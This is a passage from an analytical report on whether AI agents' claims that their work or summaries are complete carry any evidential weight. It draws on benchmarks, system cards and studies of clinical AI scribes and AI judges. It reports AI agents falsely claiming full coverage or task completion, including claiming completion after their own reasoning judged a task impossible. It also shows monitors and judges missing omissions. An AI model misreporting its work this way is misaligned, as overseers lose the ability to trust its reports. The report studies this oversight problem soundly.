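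The 22.5% is lower than the minimum of 53% for statements of full coverage in OverclaimBench, but Wang and colleagues used a narrower test. They counted a report as contradicted only if the agent's own actions, files or feedback showed it to be wrong. In one such case, Qwen3.6 reported that a web-research agent was complete and that all its citations worked, one round after Qwen3.6 had received feedback that no citations matched. They did not count an honest report that a product had passed the available tests, even if the product then failed on new cases. Such failures were common. The agents built from scratch averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases their builders had not seen.

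In 13 of the 33 runs in which a coding agent delivered an extension to existing software, Wang and colleagues found that the extended software also reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One extended documentation tool reported that its run was complete on every new case, although it had left four of the five required kinds of output empty.

### What developers measure

Developers test for false claims of completion before they release a model, and publish results in safety reports called system cards. An automated audit reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, found that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task. The same card, however, describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because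 it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the previous model, puts its rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency. In OverclaimBench, however, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading.

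Both results can be right. The fall from 65.2% to 4.6% was measured on one developer's test, and a model can improve greatly on that test while still failing often on a harder one. OverclaimBench tests whether a model will skip some of several hundred files and not mention it. A test with short tasks, or with failures the model can hardly overlook, would give it fewer opportunities to do this. Anthropic lists very long tasks and work by several agents at once among the blind spots of its automated audit.

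The overall rate of misleading reports also depends on how often the work is incomplete. In OverclaimBench, three quarters of Fable 5's incomplete reviews were misleading. If it misreported incomplete work just as often in everyday use, but left only 6% of tasks incomplete, about 4.5% of all its reports would be misleading, close to the figure from the system card. This is only an illustration, because the two tests may differ in other ways, but it shows that a low overall rate can coexist with a high rate among incomplete tasks, which are the ones an overseer is worried about.

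The developer's results and the independent ones agree on one point, that Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 and versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic's audit found less misaligned behaviour overall in Opus 5 than in Mythos 5.1, and less in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. In OverclaimBench, Opus 5 had a lower rate of misleading reports than Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Smyth and colleagues did not test Fable 5.1, so it is not known whether its improvement would carry over to reviews of hundreds of files.

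### How often deployed summaries omit something

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. A single consultation is far shorter than 400 incident reports, so the scribe has less opportunity to skip anything. In their census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues still found at least one omission in 15.4% of 565 notes, and at least one error of any kind in 31.3%.

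These figures come from running 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and having AI models compare each note with the full transcript. A model made twelve passes over the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements. After this step 618 remained, of which 23.1% were omissions.

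Clinicians' checks suggest that this procedure misses more errors than it falsely reports. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 errors that the procedure kept, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the physician also reviewed nine candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine failures. The 15.4% figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although the checks covered errors of all kinds and are weaker evidence about omissions in particular.

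Other audits found that omissions make up 54% to 86% of scribes' errors, compared with 23.1% here. Fox and colleagues show that differences in reviewing standards alone could produce a gap of that size. The two studies that report the share of *notes* with an omission differ less. Medical Economics (2026) describes a summer 2024 pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 notes from real visits and found omissions in 18%, compared with 15.4% in the other study. The two studies involved different products and reviewers, so the similar results may be partly luck.

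The physicians in the pilot also judged 94.7% of the notes to be free of significant errors. If every note had ended with the sentence "This note is complete", that sentence would have been false for the 18% of notes in which the physicians noted any omission, but for at most 5.3% if only significant omissions counted.

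## How far should the statement change a reader's belief?

A completeness statement's value as evidence depends on how much more often the system makes it when the summary is complete than when it is incomplete. A statement that is true less than half the time can therefore be stronger evidence than one that is true four times in five, which can be worth almost nothing.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

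Before reading the last line of its summary, the board should have some idea of how likely the agent was to open every report. The best guide is the base rate, the share of similar runs in which agents opened every file. In OverclaimBench, agents touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs, or 32%.

Write *C* for "the agent opened every file" and *S* for "the agent claimed full coverage". Bayes' rule gives the probability of *C* for a reader who has seen *S*, and likewise the probability of not-*C*:

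P(*C* | *S*) = P(*S* | *C*) × P(*C*) / P(*S*)

P(not-*C* | *S*) = P(*S* | not-*C*) × P(not-*C*) / P(*S*)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(*S*) and leaves:

P(*C* | *S*) / P(not-*C* | *S*) = [P(*C*) / P(not-*C*)] × [P(*S* | *C*) / P(*S* | not-*C*)]

The posterior odds, meaning the odds of full coverage after the reader has seen the claim, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the likelihood ratio measures the weight of the claim. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

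### The most a claim could be worth in OverclaimBench

Agents that had left a file untouched claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator, the rate of such claims among complete reviews, is unknown because Smyth and colleagues classified only incomplete reviews, but it cannot exceed 1. The ratio is therefore at most 1/0.528, or about 1.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 366 to 774, or 0.47, by 1.9 gives posterior odds of at most about 0.89. A claim of full coverage thus raises the probability that a review is complete from 32% to at most 47%.

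The true figure is probably lower, because not every complete run claimed full coverage. For example, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of the billing service's code, then listed the areas it had reviewed without stating that it had read every file. The share of complete runs that made the claim is unknown, so the next table shows how the figure changes with that share. It assumes that reports from the other complete runs neither claimed full coverage nor admitted a gap.

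| Complete runs that claim full coverage | Likelihood ratio of a claim | Probability of full coverage after a claim | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.89 | 47% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.70 | 45% | 15% |
| 75% | 1.42 | 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 31% | 46% |

If only half of the complete runs claimed full coverage, the claim would be slight evidence against full coverage. For the claim to raise the probability of full coverage from 32% to 95%, complete runs would have to make it about 40 times as often as incomplete ones, so incomplete runs could make it at most 2.5% of the time.

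The ceiling on the ratio is about 1.4 for Fable 5 and about 10 for Grok-4.6, which claimed full coverage in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs. But Grok-4.6 seldom mentioned its coverage, so it may rarely claim full coverage after complete runs either, and its real ratio could be far below 10.

These figures measure whether the agent opened the files, but the board cares more about whether the summary left anything out. The planted defects allow a rough estimate of how much a claim of full coverage reveals about that. Across all runs, agents failed to report 49.8% of the defects. If every complete run claimed full coverage, the rate among reports with that claim would be 46.3%. A board wondering whether the summary had left out a particular defect could therefore lower its estimate from about 50% to about 46%. The calculation is approximate because it pools all five tasks.

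### A statement made regardless of the facts

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The stronger agent was a system built on the model Qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Their statements were about finishing a task, not about covering a source, but the calculation is the same. Because the benchmark scored every run, both halves of the ratio are known:

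| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80.3%) | 113 (31.3%) |
| Claims of completion | 331 | 214 |
| Claims that were true | 267 (80.7%) | 96 (44.9%) |
| Claimed completion after solving the task | 92.1% | 85.0% |
| Claimed completion after failing | 90.1% | 47.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a claim | 1.02 | 1.8 |

A statement that an agent makes whether or not it is true gives a reader no information, however often it is true. The stronger agent's claims were true much more often than the weaker agent's, but a reader learned almost nothing from them. Someone who knew only that the stronger agent solves 80.3% of such tasks should raise their estimate that it solved this one to 80.7% on seeing its claim. The weaker agent's claim should raise the estimate from 31.3% to 44.9%.

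The figure of 1.02 is uncertain because there were only 71 failures, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1 to about 1.1. The system's first stage refused 20 tasks as impossible, all correctly, and these count as solved although the agent never claimed to have completed them. Leaving them out raises the ratio to about 1.1, so the statement should still change a reader's belief very little.

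The stronger agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in roughly 9,100 calls to the model. This was partly because its instructions reserved the command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to second-guess the first stage's verdict that a task was possible. That verdict was wrong for seven tasks. In four of them, the agent correctly identified the task as impossible in its reasoning, then claimed completion anyway.

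The declared failures don't establish that the weaker agent was more honest. Kumar and colleagues count 142 runs in which it declared failure, but 147 of its runs reached the limit of 100 steps and 147 ended without a claim of completion, so many of the declared failures may have been runs that ran out of steps. This doesn't affect the ratio of 1.8, which depends only on when the agent claimed completion.

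Kumar and colleagues also built an external alarm that monitors the stronger agent for signs of trouble, including phrases like "not working" in its reasoning and a screen that has stopped showing anything new. At one setting, the alarm sounded in 30 of the 71 failures and 19 of the 290 successes, a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 in favour of failure. When it sounded, the probability of failure therefore rose from 20% to 61%, whereas the agent's claim of completion lowered it by less than half a percentage point. But the alarm missed more than half of the failures, especially those that ended quickly and without visible difficulty.

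### How much the ratio varies between tasks

Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) found more informative claims in *BABA-Bench*. They tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one, in which an agent helps a patient get care. In one case, the agent has to replace a broken walker by finding out who will pay, getting a prescription and arranging delivery. Each model tried each case three times, and agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of the 1,974 runs.

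Reviewers who did not know the results judged that 717 of the agents' final summaries clearly claimed the case was complete, and 233 of those (32%) came from unfinished runs. Agents made the claim in about 53% of finished runs and 22% of unfinished ones, a ratio of about 2.4. A claim raised the probability that the case was finished from 47% to 68%. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify the summaries (kappa 0.48), so a different pair might have produced a somewhat different ratio.

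More of the claims may be false if a reader takes "complete" to mean that the agent also followed the rules. In 254 of the 921 finished runs, the agent had broken a rule, for example by sharing the patient's information without consent.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) shows that the weight of an agent's claim of success can vary widely between tasks. In tests where only the agent could act on the system, agents reported 45% to 48% of their failures as successes. The figure was 3% in a telecom test where the user could also act on the system, and 75.8% among coding agents that assessed their own work and stated whether they had succeeded. Even if agents always claimed success when they had succeeded, a claim would multiply the odds of success by at most about 2.2 in the first group of tests, 33 in the telecom test and 1.3 among the coding agents. A reader therefore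 needs a figure measured on similar work, because one from a different kind of task could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### What admissions and silence are worth

An agent that has opened every file has no gap to admit, so admissions are rare when coverage is complete. In OverclaimBench, agents admitted 19.6% of their incomplete reviews. If they also wrongly admitted a gap in 1% of complete reviews, an admission would be about 20 times as likely when coverage was incomplete as when it was complete, and would raise the probability of incomplete coverage from 68% to 98%. The 1% is an assumption, but the available evidence suggests false admissions are uncommon. Wang and colleagues found no contradiction in the 21 reports that admitted a shortfall, and all 20 refusals in the OSWorld tests were correct.

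Agents did not admit most gaps, so the absence of an admission is less reassuring. This does not weaken the admissions they did make as evidence of gaps. But an admission stops being evidence if the agent makes it every time. A model that ends every summary with "I may have missed something" gives the reader no more information than one that always claims completeness.

How much a reader can infer from an agent's silence about completeness depends on what the same agent does when it has covered everything. If it always reports full coverage when it achieves it, silence shows that it left something out. Silence is uninformative if it is equally likely after complete and incomplete reviews. The BABA-Bench results fall between these extremes. Among runs whose summaries did not clearly claim completion, about 35% were finished, compared with 47% of all runs. But this group also includes summaries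 that admitted the work was incomplete or described a mix of finished and unfinished work, so silence alone is probably weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

A silent report, one that leaves a gap in its coverage undisclosed, is not necessarily worse than one that claims full coverage. In OverclaimBench, agents missed fewer of the planted defects when they were silent about a gap than when they explicitly overclaimed. Four models, Grok-4.6 and the three GPT models, wrote 153 of the 213 silent reports, so the difference may have more to do with those models and the tasks on which they stayed silent than with the lack of disclosure.

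### Why asking twice adds little

A board that finds one statement weak might ask the agent, "Are you sure you covered everything?", but repeated answers of "yes" are not independent evidence. If they were, and each had a ratio of 1.9, two would multiply to about 3.6 and raise the probability of full coverage from 32% to 63%, and ten would raise it to more than 99%. Nobody can become nearly certain that an agent read 400 reports by asking it ten times.

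The ratio for a second statement must account for the first. It is the probability of a second "yes" given the first and full coverage, divided by the probability of a second "yes" given the first and incomplete coverage. An agent that has just claimed full coverage, and has opened nothing since, is likely to repeat the claim whether or not it is true. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and so is their ratio. But if the agent now admits that its coverage was incomplete, the board has new evidence.

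Starting a new run does not make the errors independent either. In BABA-Bench, Vasudevan and colleagues ran each model three times on each case. When a model acted without a required permission in at least one run of a case, it did so in at least two of the three runs 68% of the time. Different models shared errors too. In seven hard cases, agents achieved all the required outcomes in 52 runs, but all 52 broke a rule, usually because the agent had missed the same permission as the others. These are errors in the work, not false statements about it, but they suggest that a second run may miss the same things as the first and then make the same claim.

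### What economics adds

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much information an interested party's statement can convey. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it.

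In a standard version of the model, the sender knows a number ω, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to estimate ω correctly, and the sender wants the estimate to be ω + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias. Here, ω is the share of the 400 reports that the agent opened. If *b* is 0.12, an agent that opened half of them wants the board to believe it opened 62%.

The board cannot take exact figures at face value, because the agent would add 12 points to each, so only vaguer messages can be credible. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the agent reveals only which of several intervals contains ω, and each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With a bias of 0.12, at most two intervals fit, 0 to 26% and 26% to 100%. The board would estimate 13% on hearing the lower message and 63% on hearing the higher one. An agent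 that opened exactly 26% wants an estimate of 38%, midway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. Agents that opened less prefer the lower message, and agents that opened more prefer the higher one.

Once *b* reaches 0.25, a second interval no longer fits, and the message carries no information. The message is also uninformative if the agent wants the board to believe in full coverage no matter what it did. Such an agent sends whichever message the board finds most convincing, so the board should ignore them all. The likelihood ratio is then 1, much as it was for the stronger agent in the OSWorld tests.

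As the model assumes, an AI system gives up nothing by making a bare completeness statement, and a reader who has neither the source nor the action record can't check it. The model's other assumptions may not fit an AI system. It assumes that the sender knows the truth, but an AI system may not know what it left out. It assumes that the sender has a goal that conflicts with the receiver's, but Smyth and colleagues only suspect that training gives agents such a goal by rewarding reports that look complete. It also assumes that both sides know the size of the bias and act strategically.

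Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested this last assumption by giving eight language models the role of the sender. They told each model the number, its own bias and how it would be scored. The models typically stated the true number plus the bias rather than a vague interval, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. On a scale where 0 is no information and 1 is full revelation, the messages averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. The average leaves out one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

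AI systems can therefore be more informative than the theory predicts, but a completeness statement contains no number for the reader to correct. An agent can say "I read every report" whether it opened 40 reports or 390. Asking how many it opened might reveal more, although some agents in OverclaimBench also gave false counts.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a second approach, begun by Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), whose main assumption is that the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, because the information is verifiable. Suppose that agents could show the board a genuine action record, and that the share of reports they had opened was spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the board assumed that an agent showing no record had opened half of the reports, every agent that had opened more than half would gain by showing its record. The remaining agents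 would average 25%, so those above 25% would show theirs too. This would continue until only agents that had opened almost nothing stayed silent, and the board would be right to assume the worst about them.

This argument works only if the receiver can verify what the sender shows, and knows that the sender has the evidence and could show it without effort or expense. A process claim can meet these conditions if software outside the agent's control keeps the action record, but a content claim usually can't. The argument also assumes that senders disclose evidence whenever it makes them look better, which agents do not reliably do. Two of the silent reports that Smyth and colleagues describe came from agents that had read 2% and 78% of the lines, so assuming the worst would have greatly underestimated how much the second had read. A board that can obtain the action record directly doesn't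 need to interpret the agent's silence.

### Does a better model's statement deserve more trust?

A natural objection is that these calculations treat all models alike, when a reader has good reason to give a better model's claims more credence. In BABA-Bench, 88% of Claude Opus 5's clear claims of completion were true, compared with 30% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model.

A model's claim that its summary is complete should raise a reader's belief that it finished the work by 6 percentage points for Opus 5 and about 16 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 5 finished 81.6% of its runs and Haiku 4.5 finished 13.5%, and these rates are the starting point for the reader's belief. Dividing the odds of completion after the claim by the odds before it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for Opus 5 and 2.8 for Haiku 4.5. The reader has good reason to trust Opus 5's work, but nearly all of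 that reason comes from its high completion rate.

Better models don't necessarily make less informative statements. A model that rarely failed, and usually admitted it when it did, would have both a high base rate and a high ratio. In the BABA-Bench and OSWorld comparisons, the better model's statements were less informative, but these comparisons cover only two pairs of models, and the estimate of how often Opus 5 falsely claims completion is based on just 26 unfinished runs.

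A base rate measured on ordinary tasks is too high for harder ones. In the OSWorld tests, the stronger agent was right 88% of the time when it claimed completion within ten steps, but only 41% of the time when it did so after more than fifty. A reader who relied on the agent's overall record of 80% would have been far too confident about the long runs.

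## Can a model tell what it has left out?

An AI system that hasn't detected an omission can sincerely but falsely state, "I have covered all relevant items." Asking it to review its work may not correct the mistake, because the weakness that caused the omission can also keep the review from finding it. An agent that judged a near miss to be routine will probably judge it routine again. An agent that never opened a subfolder won't discover the report inside by rereading its own summary. If a sub-agent flagged a report and the main agent dropped it while merging, the main agent can detect the omission only by returning to the sub-agent's findings.

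### The hope that models would report their own gaps

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries, including their own. They were working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily evaluate. Someone who would struggle to find an omission in a summary might easily confirm it once a model has pointed it out. In their example, a summary describes a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

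In one experiment, people looked for as many flaws as they could find in summaries of passages a few pages long. Those who saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the same model had written the summaries, its critiques raised the share in which people found any flaw from 54% to 78%. Most of the critiques were about missing content, so the model was probably identifying some of its own omissions. Some summaries contained a flaw that a human author had deliberately hidden. People found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

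These results show that a model can suggest possible omissions for a person to check. They don't show that it can tell a complete summary from an incomplete one, because it had to criticise every summary, even a perfect one, and people decided which critiques were right.

Saunders and colleagues also compared what the model could detect with what it could put into words. They had it write two summaries, then chose between them using the model's own estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw, and separately using people's ratings of how serious the flaws described in its written critiques were. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better summaries, so the estimates reflected something about quality that the critiques left out. This gap was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones.

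The model might have learned only that summaries in a certain style tend to be poor, without knowing what was wrong with this one. On two simpler tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates.

A follow-up question might get a model to mention a flaw it has already detected, but it can reveal an undetected omission only if it also makes the model check again.

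### Finding deleted lines in 2025

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect omissions under very favourable conditions. Each of 14 models received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The original and the copy together averaged only about 5,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), the models did not have to judge relevance, and a simple program could have solved the task perfectly.

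They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the lines named that were really missing) and recall (the share of the missing lines that the model named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%. No model scored above 40% on the software changes. Three models also took a reversed test, in which they had to find foreign lines inserted into the documents at the same rate. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software changes. Their scores for deleted lines were about 57 percentage points lower on average.

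The models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher rate of deletion produces longer gaps, and that a model can recite a long missing passage more easily than many scattered lines. Part of the effect may also come from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly names five others. Its F1 is 84% if 50 lines are missing, but 57% if only five are. Either way, a summary that omits four reports out of 400 is closer to the harder case, where few lines are missing.

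Putting the words "missing line" wherever a line had been deleted raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9% to 83.3% and that of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, from 40.2% to 62.1%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to how attention works. A language model weights each earlier piece of text using a "key" computed from that piece. A deleted line has no key, so the model has nothing to attend to, and a placeholder supplies one. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because placeholders also reveal the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader. Nobody can add placeholders to a real summary without already knowing what is missing.

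These models are now several generations old. A current agent could probably solve the task by running a program that compares the two texts line by line. That comparison wouldn't work for a four-page summary of 400 reports, where nearly every sentence is reworded and most of the source is rightly left out.

### Newer models reviewing lists

Chen and colleagues, who argued that no reviewer can certify that a list is complete, also measured how often models find missing items. They showed GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words. Each list came with a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed answer key naming the words that fitted the rule. Some keys were correct, some included two wrong words and some lacked two right ones. To find an omission, the model only had to check the 15 words against the rule.

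GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the wrong words and 63.6% of the missing ones, but it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the keys that were already complete. A proposed addition had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.8 (1/0.544) in favour of the key being incomplete. It was therefore only weak evidence that something was missing, although a person could quickly check the proposed word.

Chen and colleagues subtract GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate from its detection rate for omissions and conclude that the two were indistinguishable. This comparison is unfavorable to the model, since any addition to a complete key counted as a false alarm but only the right word counted as a detection. Smaller models did worse in a similar test with lists of synonyms. Two versions of Qwen2.5 caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest version found 37.5% of the missing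 words, but it proposed more than five unsupported additions for each complete list.

Reasoning before answering can help a lot if the rule is clear. When GPT-5.1 had to list every word that fitted a rule, its F1 was 67% without reasoning and 98% with it, probably because reasoning let it apply the rule to one word at a time. Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for a computer program and work out from a description what counted as correct. Claude Opus 4.8 improved substantially, but GPT-5.1 did not. Deciding which incident reports are relevant is more like interpreting a description than checking words for double letters, so reasoning may not reliably help there either.

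### Eight AI judges and 500 pairs of clinical notes

Fox and colleagues ran a test much closer to the board's problem. Their benchmark contains 500 pairs of notes from simulated medical consultations. Each pair has a clean version, checked against a list of facts from the transcript, and a copy with one known error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. They used 495 of the pairs in the main test.

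They built eight AI judges from the same GPT-family model by varying three things: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note left out nothing important, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they asked it once or combined eight answers. Each judge read the transcript and one note at a time.

The paired scores below are the share of pairs in which a judge rated the flawed note lower than its clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show how often each judge flagged a single note as faulty.

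| Judge | Paired score, added or altered facts | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight answers | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
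| Support only, score, asked once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight answers | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The paired score also overstates how useful they would be to an overseer, who has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. The judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. A pass from this judge had a likelihood ratio of 93.5/91.7, or about 1.02, in favour of completeness, so it should change a reader's belief very little. The stronger agent's claims of completion in the OSWorld tests had the same ratio.

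### Rewording, voting and optimising the prompt

Fox and colleagues tried several ways to improve the judges. Telling a judge to check completeness as well as support raised its paired score on omissions by 0.04 to 0.08, but the judge also flagged more clean notes. Combining eight answers instead of asking once added about 0.04 on average.

They also edited the prompt of a judge from their own company's product. Deleting the line that omissions were not errors didn't help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% limit they considered usable.

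They then used GEPA, a method in which a language model reads a judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. The best rewrite for the strongest of the eight judges seemed to help on the 20 consultations used to select it, but it raised the paired score by only 0.004 on 47 consultations the search had not used.

Allowing the judge to reason before answering helped more, raising the paired score of a simple judge that checked completeness from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved detection of added and altered facts, so omissions remained much harder to find than those errors.

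### Listing the facts first

Two methods worked better, and both replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions about whether a particular fact is present.

Fox and colleagues designed the first as a pipeline. One model lists the important facts in the transcript (about 39) without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

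The other method uses a single prompt from an early GEPA search. The prompt instructs the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. It performed poorly at first because the judge had no reasoning allowance and little room to write. When the researchers gave the judge room to follow the instruction, the method became the best detector in the study. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10 in at least two of three runs.

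| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag, in favour of an omission | about 9 | about 6 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of completeness | about 1.3 | about 1.5 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

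A flag from either method is fairly strong evidence of an omission, but a pass is still weak evidence of completeness. If 15.4% of notes contain an omission, as the census of commercial scribes found, a flag from the single prompt would raise the probability of an omission to about 52%, while a pass would lower it only to about 11%.

The list alone explains only part of the improvement. On the 47 consultations kept for testing, giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts into one number loses much of the benefit, because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes the average. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage, and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%.

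The pipeline's results warrant caution because Fox and colleagues build evaluation tools commercially, and the pipeline finds omissions much as they built the benchmark, by listing facts from the transcript. However, they also tested a simpler fact-by-fact method with different prompts, which reached a similar paired score of 0.80. They then gave a physician, one of the authors, ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges had given different verdicts, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten.

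The error rates also changed on notes from real products, which tend to lack several facts instead of one. At the original settings, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of notes that an earlier review had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the cleared notes that were flagged may have had real omissions that the review missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission and 5.2% of the cleared notes. A hospital would therefore have to calibrate such a method on its own notes before relying on its flags.

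### When the missing fact appears somewhere else

Neither method reliably found an omission if the note restated the fact elsewhere. In one of the study's examples, the examination section of a note no longer records a critical finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it. The benchmark's main test included 57 such cases. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four, or 7%, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

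In 55 of the 61 pairs in the full benchmark where the note still contained the fact, the remaining mention was under a different heading. A doctor who reads the whole note could still find it, so it is reasonable to argue that nothing is missing, but a doctor who reads only the examination section would see no sign of it. Whether this counts as an omission depends on whether the relevance standard specifies where a fact must appear.

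The same thing could happen in the board's summary. If a serious injury appears only in a sentence about repair costs, the summary would still pass a check for whether it mentions the incident. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but did not test this.

### Do human reviewers have the same weakness?

People also miss omissions, but perhaps not more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

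The comparison with AI judges is loose, because the messages were different documents from the clinical notes and the physicians had no source document to check them against. One possible explanation for the result is that physicians already have a rough list in mind of what a good reply should contain. They still missed most of the omissions, so replacing an AI reviewer with a human one would not by itself make a completeness statement reliable.

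### Is a second model's agreement independent evidence?

A second model's agreement adds little if that model would probably have agreed even if the summary had left something out. The best of the eight judges passed 91.7% of notes with an omission and 93.5% of clean ones. If two such judges made independent errors, they would both pass about 84% of the notes with an omission and 87% of the clean ones, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement would still be only about 1.04.

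Models from different companies share this weakness. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, and it did no better than chance when the fact was restated elsewhere. It was a more useful judge of single notes. With the better of the two designs, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of clean ones. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in the GPT-family judges but could not switch off in Gemini. A pass from Gemini still had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

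Two models can share a weakness without missing the same items, and these results don't measure how often their omissions overlap. The two listing methods offer some indirect evidence, although both used the same GPT-family model as the judge. Across 112 consultations, the single prompt caught at least one omission in 77 and the pipeline in 59. If their successes had been independent, both would have failed in about 17 consultations. Both failed in 28, but this may be because some consultations were harder or contributed fewer flawed notes. Using both methods still slightly raised the number of consultations with a detected omission, from 77 to 84.

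Running the same model again has limits too. Chen and colleagues had each of four sizes of Qwen2.5 attempt a list ten times, then combined each model's attempts. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the correct items, which means that many items a model left out once were missing from all ten attempts. Each model then filtered its combined list, but the filtered lists were not consistently better than a single attempt.

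A second model can make a summary look more reliable without making it more complete. If it mainly removes unsupported statements, the summary will have fewer visible errors but just as many omissions. Chen and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in a working system whose answer keys had been through several rounds of AI review. Omissions outnumbered wrongly included answers by about ten to one.

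A second model's agreement that the summary is complete is stronger evidence if that model lists the relevant items from the source before it sees the summary. The first model's omissions then can't influence the list, although both models may have the same idea of what is relevant.

### What "Did you miss anything?" can achieve

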